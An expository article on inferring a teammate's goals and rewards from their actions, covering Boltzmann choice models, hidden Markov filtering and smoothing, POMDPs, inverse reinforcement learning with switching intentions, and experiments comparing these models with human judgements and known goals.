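# Inferring a teammate's goals and rewards from their actions: hidden Markov models, partially observable planning and their limits

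## The problem and the models used to state it

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. The problem arises whenever a machine works with someone who does not state every intention. Suppose an office robot sees a colleague get up and start across a room with a printer at one end and a coffee machine at the other. The robot should fetch paper if the colleague is going to print, because the printer's tray is empty, or a clean cup if the colleague wants coffee. It can observe the colleague's movements but not the goal, and it has to choose what to fetch before the colleague arrives.

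The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) distinguishes goal recognition from activity recognition, which labels what a person is doing at the moment, such as "walking". Goal recognition tries to identify the person's final objective, and so also predicts later actions. In the simplest setting, called keyhole recognition, the person acts without regard to the observer and may not know that anyone is watching, and the observer does nothing to make recognition easier. The models below start from this setting.

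### Why look for a goal

A machine could instead record what people do in each situation and do the same, a method that robotics calls behaviour cloning. This does not work for a helper, because a robot that copies a person's walk to the coffee machine has not helped that person get coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a related point about copying desires. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, but the robot should not adopt getting coffee for itself as a goal. Its aim should always be to maximise the person's reward, which it learns about by watching them.

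Copying a colleague's past behaviour also predicts badly when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a small change in the environment can make a learned rule of behaviour useless, while the reward behind it still applies and at most needs extending to the new situations. If a table is put in the colleague's usual path, a record of past walks has no entry for the square beside the table, but an observer that knows the colleague wants coffee can work out the detour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a reward can carry over to new conditions "in principle". The qualification matters because more than one reward can lie behind the same behaviour, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized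 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses.

People's judgements about an agent's goal depend heavily on its surroundings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. In two of the displays the dot took the same path around a wall. When the wall was solid, participants gave A and B similar ratings until the dot had passed it. When the wall had a gap, they rated B markedly lower while the dot was still going around, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A lookup from movements to goals could not have produced this difference, because the movements were the same.

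### A model of how the person chooses

To reason like this, the observer needs a forward model, which predicts what the person would do if they had a given goal. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the person values it. A goal is the special case in which the person values one outcome and every step before it has a small negative reward.

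Suppose the office is a row of seven floor squares, with the printer on square 1, the coffee machine on square 7 and the colleague on square 4. The colleague can step left or right, and every step succeeds. Each step has a reward of −1 until the colleague reaches the goal, after which the reward is 0. Future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Baker and colleagues set the rewards in their mazes the same way, except that the dot could also move diagonally, for a reward of −√2, or stand still, for a reward of −1.

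A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To judge a single action one needs the action value Q(s,a), the total discounted reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In a small problem a computer can start from arbitrary values and apply the equation again and again until the numbers settle. In the corridor one can simply count. If the colleague wants the printer, a step left from square 4 costs 1 and leaves two steps to go, so Q = −3. A step right costs 1 and leaves four, so Q = −5.

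A person who always took the action with the highest Q would never step right on the way to the printer. Real people wander a bit, and a model that gave such a step probability zero would have to drop the printer for good after a single stray step. Most methods therefore assume Boltzmann choice, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)).

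The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available to the person, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is often shortened to π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). The number β sets how strongly the person favors actions with higher value. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1 and mistakes become rare, especially those that lose the most value. The two steps in the corridor differ in value by 2, so the colleague steps toward the goal with probability 0.73 when β is 0.5, 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.98 when β is 2. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, describe β as governing how likely the person is to leave the rational path "for unexplained reasons", so it covers whatever the rest of the model leaves out. People's actual mistakes may not follow this formula.

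### Two things that can be hidden

So far the goal has stayed fixed, but a hidden Markov model (HMM) lets it change. An HMM has an unseen state, which can change at each step, and a visible event at each step. It is defined by a starting distribution over the unseen states, transition probabilities for how the state changes, and emission probabilities for each visible event given the state. Here the unseen states are "wants the printer" and "wants coffee", and the goal switches between two steps with probability ε. The visible event is the direction of the step. With β = 1, the emission probability of a step left is 0.88 under the first goal and 0.12 under the second. These numbers come from the planning model, whereas in speech recognition, an early use of HMMs, one would estimate them from recordings.

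In an HMM, the visible event depends only on the hidden state. The corridor meets this condition because the two possible steps differ in value by 2 on every square between the ends, so the colleague's position there does not affect the chance of each step. In a room with walls, that chance depends on both the goal and where the person stands. Baker and colleagues therefore call their 2007 version for mazes a dynamic Bayes net, which can be treated here as an HMM that also takes the visible position as input at every step. Updating the probabilities of the goals as the steps arrive is called filtering.

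The colleague may be in the dark too. Suppose the coffee machine is sometimes broken and nobody can tell from the desk. The state of the world now includes "working" or "broken", and the colleague has to act without seeing that part of it. The model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a set of observations added and a probability O(o|s′,a) of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The decision-maker carries a belief b, a probability distribution over what they cannot see, and after each action and observation revises it:

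b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s).

The sum over the old states s applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, and the factor in front reweights the result by the probability of the observation in each new state. Suppose the colleague starts with a belief of 0.5 that the machine works, and from square 5 can see a light that is on with probability 0.9 if the machine works and 0.2 if it does not. The colleague steps right and sees the light on. The colleague's belief that the machine works rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), about 0.82.

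A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so a step can be worth taking for the information it provides. For example, a colleague who wants coffee, and would otherwise do some printing, may step right to check the coffee machine, see no light and turn back. An observer that assumes the colleague already knew the machine's state can only explain this as a mistake or a change of mind.

"Hidden" has two meanings in this literature: the person's goal can be hidden from the observer, or the machine's state can be hidden from the person. In each case, whoever lacks the information holds a belief about it. Either can occur without the other, but the term POMDP is used for both. In Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models of how people read each other's beliefs and desires, the POMDP describes the person being observed, who sees only part of the world. In work on assistance, it can describe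 the helper, who cannot see the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the "hidden-goal MDP" of Fern and colleagues (2014) as an example. The two uses are easy to confuse. *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind* (2024) introduces the POMDP of Bayesian theory of mind first in terms of the person's unobservable mental states and, in the next sentence, in terms of that person's uncertain view of the surroundings.

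### Running the model backwards

The forward model gives the probability of actions given a goal. The observer wants the probability of a goal given actions, and Bayes' rule turns one into the other. For a goal g that stays fixed, and actions a₁ to aₜ taken in states s₁ to sₜ,

P(g | actions, states) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁|s₁,g) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ,g).

P(g) is the prior, the observer's belief about the goal before the first step. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability that the printer is the goal rises to 0.88 after one step left and 0.98 after a second. If the observer knows that this colleague goes for coffee four times out of five, the first step left raises that probability only from 0.20 to 0.65. This procedure, called inverse planning, infers goals or beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how the person plans.

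The observer can use the same quantities to predict the colleague's next action, by averaging each action's probability over the goals, with each goal weighted by its current probability. If the goals start out equally likely and the first step goes left, the chance that the second step also goes left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. A helper can use this number directly because it accounts for both the uncertainty about the goal and the colleague's tendency to stray.

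The variable g can also stand for a whole reward function instead of a single destination. The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the estimation of a reward function from observed behaviour. Because the space of candidate functions is enormous, researchers usually restrict it by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a), and estimate only the weights w. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, a learning system recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and the researchers then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

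The problem comes from plan recognition, machine learning and cognitive science. Plan recognition is the oldest of the three. Schank and Abelson in 1977 and Kautz and Allen in 1986 described in logical form which actions serve which goals. Later researchers added probabilities, but Baker and colleagues objected in 2009 that they had to specify the probability of each action under each goal in advance or estimate it from a large collection of past behaviour. A planning model can compute these probabilities even for a setting where no behaviour has been recorded. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) came out of machine learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set the task of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour, described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal, and used a heuristic to choose one. In 2007 Ramachandran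 and Amir instead inferred a probability distribution over reward functions. In cognitive science, the idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we understand others by expecting them to pursue their desires efficiently in the light of their beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this into a Bayesian model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and their later experiments compared such models with people's ratings. Those experiments are evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the interpretations are right, because the dots people watched had no goals of their own and followed paths drawn by the experimenters.

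### What the observer has to assume

To infer a person's goals or rewards with Bayes' rule, a machine needs a list of the possible ones, a behavioural model, and a model of what the person knows. Even the human participants in the 2009 study were given equivalent information in a cover story. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, that each was heading for a goal, and that aliens could pass through gaps but not through walls. Letters on the screen marked the goals.

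The list of goals matters because the rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals and leaves none for any other. If the colleague is on the way to open a window beside square 2, two steps left still give the printer a probability of 0.98. In IRL, the features limit the answer in the same way, because it cannot include a want that no feature expresses. Van-Horenbeke and Peer treat recognition with an unknown set of goals as a separate problem, in which the system has to detect that what it observes belongs to none of its existing classes.

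The behavioural model is the assumed link from reward and belief to action, here Boltzmann choice with some value of β. It determines how much each step counts as evidence. An observer that starts with equal priors and sets β to 2 is 98 per cent sure that the colleague's goal is coffee after seeing one step to the right. If the colleague was only stepping round a bag, the observer still fetches the cup.

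The simplest assumption about what the person knows is that they know everything relevant. Baker and colleagues made this assumption in 2009, setting the person's belief equal to the actual layout of the maze, and presented it as a special case. It is often harmless in an office where nothing has moved. But if someone swapped the two machines overnight, a colleague who has not heard will still walk left to print. An observer that assumes the colleague knows about the swap will wrongly infer that they want a drink, and will bring a cup.

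## Tracking a goal that may change

People change their minds, or finish one errand and start another. The formula for a fixed goal works badly in both cases because it gives a step from five minutes ago the same weight as the latest one. If someone takes ten steps towards one end of a long corridor and then turns round, they have to take ten steps back before the formula rates the two ends as equally likely. The hidden Markov model avoids this by letting the goal switch between steps.

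### The filter

Let bₜ(g) be the observer's belief that the person's goal at step t is g, given every step through t. Let the policy π_g(a|s) be the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s, and let T(g|g′) be the probability that a person with goal g′ at one step has goal g at the next. The simplest choice of T keeps the old goal with probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other goals on the list.

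Before the person acts again, the observer allows for a change of goal that it could not see. It replaces its old belief in g by Σ T(g|g′) bₜ₋₁(g′), where the sum runs over the old goals g′. When the action arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each of these predicted beliefs by the probability of that action under the goal in question:

bₜ(g) ∝ π_g(aₜ|sₜ) Σ T(g|g′) bₜ₋₁(g′).

Two assumptions keep the equation short. The first is that the person's action depends only on their current goal and position, so the observer can keep the old belief and discard the earlier steps. The second is that the rate at which the goal changes does not depend on where the person is or what they have finished, which is a crude picture of how people work. If ε is 0, the sum equals the old belief and the equation becomes the fixed-goal formula.

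The corridor now has a toolbox at its left end and a first-aid kit at its right end, and the person starts midway between them. Each step still has a reward of −1, and with β at about 0.69 the person steps towards the goal with probability 0.8. The value of ε is 0.1, and the two goals are equally likely at the start.

The person steps right, and the observer's belief that the goal is the kit rises to 0.80. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, and a second step right raises it to 0.592/(0.592 + 0.052), or 0.92. Then the person steps left. Allowing for a switch again lowers the belief to 0.84. The step left is four times as probable if the goal is the toolbox as if it is the kit, so it lowers the belief further, to 0.56. With ε = 0, the final belief would be 0.80, because the step left would cancel one of the steps right.

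### What the switching probability buys and costs

A positive ε lets the observer adjust quickly when the goal changes. If the person takes another step left, the belief in the kit drops to 0.23, while a fixed-goal observer's belief is still 0.50. The difference grows with the length of the walk. With ε = 0.1, the belief in the kit never exceeds 0.96, however many steps the person takes to the right, and from there two steps left lower it to 0.28.

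*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) shows the same effect with a target that heads for three goals in turn. All four algorithms tested identified the first goal. After the target turned towards the second goal, the two algorithms that modelled the goal as a Markov process soon gave the second goal a high probability, but the two that treated the goal as fixed failed to react.

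Allowing for goal changes makes the observer less accurate about people who have not changed their minds. In the corridor, a person who wants the kit throughout still steps the wrong way one time in five. After ten steps right and one stray step left, a fixed-goal observer correctly remains practically certain that the person wants the kit, but the observer with ε = 0.1 lowers that probability to 0.63. A helper that was about to open the kit would hesitate for no good reason. The observer cannot tell from a single step whether the person strayed or switched goals, so its interpretation depends on the values of β and ε chosen beforehand. The person may also have turned back after learning something new, as the colleague did on seeing no light at the coffee machine.

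The value of ε also means little without the time between updates. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, used this filter on a robot arm that pushes connectors together after a person has lined them up. They set the probability of keeping the same intention at 0.99 for each update. The robot updates its belief 30 times a second, so this setting implies about a one in four chance that the intention changes at least once within any second.

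A robot should not act on every change in a belief that shifts this easily. In the same system, the robot concludes that the person is aligning a part only after the probability has stayed above 0.8 for at least two seconds, and abandons that conclusion only when the probability falls below 0.25. The robot therefore does not push when a hand passes over a part on its way elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also had to soften the likelihood, because predicting each wrist position from the previous measurement made the belief swing too sharply.

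### Revising earlier guesses

Filtering gives the best estimate of the goal now. Smoothing goes back and estimates what the goal was at an earlier step, using the later steps as well. For this the observer needs the probability hₜ(g) of everything the person did after step t, given that the goal at step t was g. It sets h to 1 at the last step and works backwards:

hₜ(g) = Σ T(g′|g) π_g′(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) hₜ₊₁(g′).

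The smoothed belief at step t is proportional to bₜ(g) × hₜ(g). In the walk right, right, left, left, the filter's belief in the kit at step three is 0.56. The fourth step, left, has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 if the person wanted the kit at step three and 0.74 if they wanted the toolbox. Multiplying and rescaling gives a smoothed belief in the kit of 0.31. The table shows the belief in the kit at each step.

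| Step | Filter, ε = 0 | Filter, ε = 0.1 | Smoothed after step 4, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2, right | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3, left | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 4, left | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In hindsight, the teammate probably changed goals between the second and third steps, although the filter still gave the kit a slightly higher probability at the third step. Smoothing a fixed-goal model would give 0.50 in every row, because that model assumes the goal stays the same throughout.

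The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of goals. After right, right, left, that sequence is the kit throughout, with the last step a stray one, and its probability is 0.54. After a second step left, the most probable sequence is the kit for two steps and then the toolbox for two, with a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the kit throughout. The second step left therefore also changes the most probable explanation of the first. A helper needs the filter's current value to choose what to do next. Smoothing is more useful for working out when the person switched goals, or for learning from recordings afterwards.

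### Plans made of smaller plans

In the corridor model, the goal is as likely to change halfway along as at the moment when the person picks up the kit. But a real errand tends to end when its goal is reached, and it is usually part of a larger task. Someone treating a cut, for example, walks to the kit and then back to the bench without having changed their mind. The model in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) accounts for both facts.

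In an abstract hidden Markov model, the person follows a stack of policies. The top policy, say "treat the cut", selects a lower policy, such as "fetch the kit", based on the current state. That policy may select another below it, and the lowest policy selects actions. Each policy has a set of states in which it can end, with a probability of ending in each. A policy can end only after the one it selected has ended. When a policy ends, the one above it selects another based on the current state, unless it ends too. The ending probabilities play the role of ε but depend on place, so "fetch the kit" can end only at the kit. The observer may also see the person's position only through a noisy sensor, which makes the position hidden too. The observer must then infer from the sensor readings which policy is running at every level.

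With ten policies at each of five levels, there are 100,000 possible stacks, and each extra level multiplies that number by ten. Bui and colleagues avoided tracking every stack separately by using a conditional independence between levels. If the observer knew the person's exact positions and when every policy had started and ended, the levels below a given policy would be independent of the levels above it, given that policy, its starting time and its starting state. For example, if the person is fetching the kit, their reason for fetching it doesn't affect how they walk there. The observer could then store its belief as a chain of small tables, each linking one level to the next.

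In practice the observer does not know those positions and times, so it uses a particle filter. The filter keeps a set of samples, called particles, each of which is one possible history of positions and endings. With every new sensor reading, it extends each particle by a random draw and weights the particle by how well it accounts for the reading. Within each particle, the chain of tables gives exact probabilities for the policies, and a weighted average over the particles gives the observer's belief. This mix of sampling and exact calculation is called Rao-Blackwellisation. The sampled part stays the same size however deep the hierarchy is, so the method scales well to plans with many levels. Bui and colleagues used it in a real-time system that recognised people's behaviour in video from several surveillance cameras.

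Saria and Mahadevan (2004), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extended the model to teams. In their example, a football attack consists of a series of passes, each of which requires one player to kick the ball and another to receive it. The players share one joint policy down to the level of a single pass. Below that, each player has a separate stack, because teammates don't coordinate how they move their feet.

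A team model also needs a rule for when a joint policy ends. Under one rule, it ends only when every member has finished, and those who finish early wait. This suits a pass, which is complete when one player has kicked the ball and the other has it. Under a second rule, it ends as soon as any member finishes, so two players chasing a loose ball both stop when one of them gets it. The computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of team members and levels. With Saria and Mahadevan's particle filter, it grows in proportion to the team's size under the first rule and slightly faster under the second.

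The test simulated two people moving about a laboratory, with all the probabilities set by hand. The observer had to infer, for example, whether the two were leaving together or separately. With 500 particles, the answers were close to those of exact inference. This is good evidence for the approximation, but it does not show how well the model would work on a real team, whose movements do not follow probabilities the observer already knows.

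### Learned and computed emissions

So far a planner has supplied the values of π_g(a|s), but one can also learn them from recordings.

In *An Architecture for Understanding Intent Using a Novel Hidden Markov Formulation*, Kelley, King and colleagues (2008) learned the probabilities of their hidden Markov models (HMMs) from the robot's own behaviour. Their wheeled robot first followed, met and passed by a person several times, recording whether its distance and angle to the person were increasing, decreasing or constant. From these recordings it estimated one HMM for each activity, with hidden states for stages such as approaching and stopping. It used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden stages and re-estimating the probabilities from those estimates. The robot then stood still and watched two people. It converted their positions into each person's point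 of view and compared how probable its observations were under each HMM.

The people knew which activity they were performing, so the robot's answers could be checked. The robot identified the activity correctly in all ten cases. In eight of them, the correct activity ranked first within the first 10 per cent of the run and stayed there. In the other two, both meetings, the robot first mistook the meeting for passing by and settled on the right answer only after about half the run. In two longer runs, the people switched between activities without pausing, and the robot followed the changes. The test was small, with ten cases and three activities, but it involved a physical robot and real people.

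Kelley and colleagues handled changing intentions by using only the latest 30 observations, about two seconds of video. This discards old evidence more abruptly than a switching probability does, because each observation keeps its full weight until it drops out of the window.

They also argued that their models carry over to new places, because two people who are meeting approach each other wherever they are. This works on an open floor, but walls can force a detour. If a wall separates the two people and the only door is behind one of them, that person has to walk away from the other in order to meet them, and a model trained without walls would count the growing distance as evidence against a meeting. A planner that has the map predicts the detour, even without recordings from that room. However, an error in the planner's assumptions about the person affects every probability it produces,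 whereas a model learned from recordings at least reflects what someone did. The planner's rewards can themselves come from data.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues used planner-based emissions in their 2009 maze experiments to find out what people assume about goals when they watch something move. They compared four models. The fixed-goal model allows one destination and treats every detour as noise. The changing-goal model is the filter described above. The subgoal model keeps one final destination but allows a stop on the way. The last-move model uses only the latest step and assumes the agent is heading for whatever it just moved towards.

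The last-move model is the changing-goal model with the switching probability set to 1, provided a "switch" means drawing a goal from the whole list, including the current one. Under this definition, a switching probability of 0.25 with three equally likely goals means the goal actually changes after about one step in six. In the corridor, where a switch always leads to the other goal, earlier moves have no effect on the inference when ε = 0.5.

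In Experiment 1, the 16 participants saw 99 stimuli, made by stopping the dot at different points along its paths through the mazes. At each stop they chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The experimenters turned the ratings into proportions and compared the averages with each model's probabilities. The changing-goal model fitted best, with β = 2.0 and a switching probability of 0.25. The table gives the correlations for all three experiments, cross-validated to avoid favouring a model just because it has more adjustable parameters.

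| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move model comes very close to the changing-goal model in Experiment 1, because all four models give similar answers on most of the stimuli. They differ on a few displays in which the dot went around the wall even though the wall had a gap. Just past the wall, the dot's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, and the last-move model rated the two about equal. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the dot had not used the gap. When the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because it counted all the earlier steps. Only the changing-goal model clearly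 matched people's judgements at both points.

Experiment 2 tested smoothing. Another group of 16 watched a longer stretch of each path and then judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier, marked point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models have to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied, which is why those two correlations fall below 0.6. The best-fitting switching probability rose to 0.65 and β fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed, because this group was told that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The displays came from the first experiment, so 0.25 and 0.65 describe what people assumed in a particular task, not a measured rate at which goals change.

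Experiment 3 showed 23 people up to four complete paths of one alien, then asked them to judge which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the earlier paths had all bent through the same spot with no wall to explain it, people expected the alien to pass through that spot again. The subgoal model predicts this, whereas the changing-goal model attributes each bend to an arbitrary change of goal and so predicts more changes in unpredictable places. A helper whose teammate always stops at the sink on the way to the bench would do better with the subgoal model.

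The dots had no goals, so even a correlation of 0.97 shows only that a model agrees with human observers. Testing whether it infers goals correctly requires agents whose goals are known.

### Scoring against known goals

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often a model's top-ranked goal is the agent's actual goal after the model has seen different fractions of the agent's path. The paper's best model, which has separate parts for beliefs, desires and intentions, was right in 13.9 per cent of cases after a tenth of the path, 36.3 per cent at the halfway point and only 58.5 per cent after nine tenths. The figures were about the same for agents that were not in the training data. A helper gains most from a correct guess near the beginning of the path, when the model was least accurate.

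Other accuracy figures are much higher, partly because they measure something different. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports accuracy from 72.7 to 92.2 per cent across eleven standard planning problems. On one of them, a block-stacking problem with 20 candidate goals, accuracy is 91.1 per cent, but only 39.0 per cent of the goals the method selected were correct. Both figures could be right if accuracy also counts each wrong candidate that the method rejected as a correct answer. A method that rejected all 20 goals would then score 95 per cent, because 19 of them are wrong.

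In both of these tests, each agent keeps one goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) measures goal recognition when the goal changes partway through a task. A simulated person and a robot took turns at the steps of a recipe, and the person then switched to another of the 30 recipes, giving 870 ordered pairs of original and new recipes. In one condition, the person also made a mistake at one step in ten. The baseline was Jain and Argall's 2018 HMM filter.

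When the person stuck to one recipe, the filter and the new method did about equally well, and both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. After a switch, the filter took longer to settle on the new recipe. Ghose and colleagues attribute this to its short memory. Many steps serve several recipes, so some of what the person did before the switch is still evidence about the new goal. Their method keeps several subsets of the past actions and checks which subsets, combined with the latest step, fit a single recipe. In predicting a switch, a filter with an equal chance of switching to every other goal also doesn't favor recipes that could use the earlier steps. If it is certain of one recipe and ε is 0.1, each of the other 29 gets a probability of about 0.003 before the next action, whether or not that recipe uses the berries already on the table.

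They also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait and put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, while the filter had difficulty detecting it until the final step. This was a single run with a researcher, so it is only an illustration. In the larger comparison, the new method's lead reflects both better use of past observations and better evidence, because it also chooses the robot's actions to make the person's next step more revealing.

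## Learning the rewards when the goal switches

The filter in the last section started with a list of goals and a planner that gave the probability of each action under each goal. An observer with only a recording of someone's behaviour may have neither, so it must estimate the person's reward functions and find when the person switched between them. Researchers call each hidden reward function an intention and write K for the number of intentions.

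Fitting one reward function to the whole recording can give a badly wrong answer. Someone who fetches the first-aid kit and carries it back to the toolbox steps right about as often as left, so an observer fitting a single reward function would conclude that they care little about either end of the corridor. The observer starts out knowing neither the rewards nor when the person switched goals. If it knew when the switches happened, it could cut the recording into pieces and fit a reward to each by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It could find the switches by smoothing if it already had the rewards.

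### Expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) begins with a guess at the rewards and then alternates between the two tasks. The E-step ("expectation") takes the current rewards as correct and computes a weight wₜ(k) for every action, the probability that the person had intention k when they took it. This is the smoothed belief from the last section, the filter's belief multiplied by the backward term h and rescaled. Researchers call the two passes together the forward–backward algorithm. The M-step ("maximization") then takes the weights as correct and refits each reward. For intention k, it looks for the reward function that makes this sum as large as possible:

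Σ wₜ(k) log π_k(aₜ|sₜ).

The sum is over all the actions in the recording, and π_k is the Boltzmann policy that a planner derives from the reward. An action weighted 0.84 under one intention and 0.16 under another counts as 84 per cent of an observation for the first and 16 per cent for the second. The M-step also uses the weights to re-estimate the starting and switching probabilities.

Suppose a person in the corridor steps right, right and left. The observer guesses that the person steps right with probability 0.8 under intention A and 0.2 under intention B. The observer also guesses that the two intentions are equally likely at the start and that ε is 0.1. For the first step, the filter gives A a belief of 0.80 and B a belief of 0.20. The probability of the two later steps is 0.202 if the person began with A and 0.154 if they began with B. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability,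 then rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives A a weight of 0.84 for the first step. The table shows all three steps.

| Action | Filter's belief in A | h for A | h for B | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.80 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2, right | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3, left | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

In the M-step, intention A has a total weight of 2.20, of which 1.64 belongs to steps right, so its probability of a step right becomes 0.75. For B, the probability becomes 0.36 out of 0.80, or 0.45. If the observer keeps β at 0.69 and assumes that A's goal is at the right end and B's at the left, these probabilities imply that the cost of a step falls from 1 to 0.78 under A and to 0.15 under B. Under B, a step left is now only slightly more likely than a step right, because just one of the three actions went left. The weights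 also imply an expected 0.33 switches in the two gaps between actions, which raises ε to 0.17. After this round, the probability of the three actions under the model rises from 0.096 to 0.158.

The observer repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A round computed exactly never lowers the probability of the recording, but the process can still stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the starting guess matters. If both intentions start with the same reward and are equally likely, every action gets a weight of one half for each, and EM can never separate them. EM returns intentions numbered 1 to K, and the researcher names them, for example "thirsty", after looking at their reward functions.

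In the corridor, the M-step needed only a weighted count, but in a maze each new guess at the reward would normally require a new plan. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) avoids this replanning with an earlier method by Kalweit and colleagues. Under Boltzmann choice, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference between their values. If the transition probabilities are known, least squares can then estimate the reward from the observed choices.

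### Drifting, jumping and remembering

Four methods, all developed largely on recordings of animals, make different assumptions about how the reward changes.

| Method | How the reward changes | What the change can depend on | Cost of the E-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Weights on a few reward maps drift | The previous weights | No E-step over discrete intentions |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Jumps between K rewards | The current intention | nK² |
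| SWIRL | Jumps between K rewards | The current intention and state | nK² |
| PRISM | Jumps between K rewards | A learned summary of the past | nK |

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced dynamic IRL in *Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning for characterizing animal behavior* (2022). They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of a few maps that each give every place a value, and let the weights take a small random step at each moment. This suits gradual changes, such as a mouse's thirst fading as it drinks, but not sudden ones, such as a person dropping an errand. In principle, larger random steps could imitate a jump. When Zhu and colleagues varied the step-size setting from 0.01 to 10, it made little difference once there was enough data.

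Zhu and colleagues' own method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, uses the Markov chain from the last section, with a separate probability for each pair of old and new intentions. They compared it with dynamic IRL on a simulated agent that heads for the far corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Whenever the agent hits a barrier, it has a 30 per cent chance of switching between pursuing the corner and returning to the start. If it is still walking at the eighth step, it has a 50 per cent chance of giving up. The Markov chain closely tracked the probability that the agent had given up. Dynamic IRL overestimated that probability at first and underestimated it after the eighth step.

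The grid favoured Zhu and colleagues' Markov chain method because the simulated agent jumped between two rewards. Their method also predicted better than dynamic IRL when both had only one intention, so part of its lead comes from how it fits rewards. It did worse on the expected value difference for the intention of reaching the corner. This measure compares the value of the agent's own policy with that of the policy derived from the recovered reward, with both judged by the true reward. The Markov chain method had an error of 5.58, against 2.97 for dynamic IRL's best setting. Dynamic IRL did badly on the intention of giving up.

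In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the probability of switching goals depend on where the animal is, so that a switch can be more likely just after a drink than halfway to the water. Their method, SWIRL, also lets the reward depend on the last few states. They tested it on 200 simulated walks of 500 steps each, in a grid with a home and a water port. The port gives a reward only once per visit, so the value of being there depends on whether the agent was already there. The versions with location-dependent switching accurately divided the walks into home and water segments, even when the reward ignored the previous state. But only the version with both location-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards recovered the true rewards accurately.

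SWIRL gets this memory by treating a sequence of states as a single state. In a maze with 127 places, a memory of two states (the current one and the one before) gives 127² = 16,129 combinations, and each additional state multiplies that by 127. Ke and colleagues report that a run with a two-state memory took 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and a run with a four-state memory took two to three hours on a different one.

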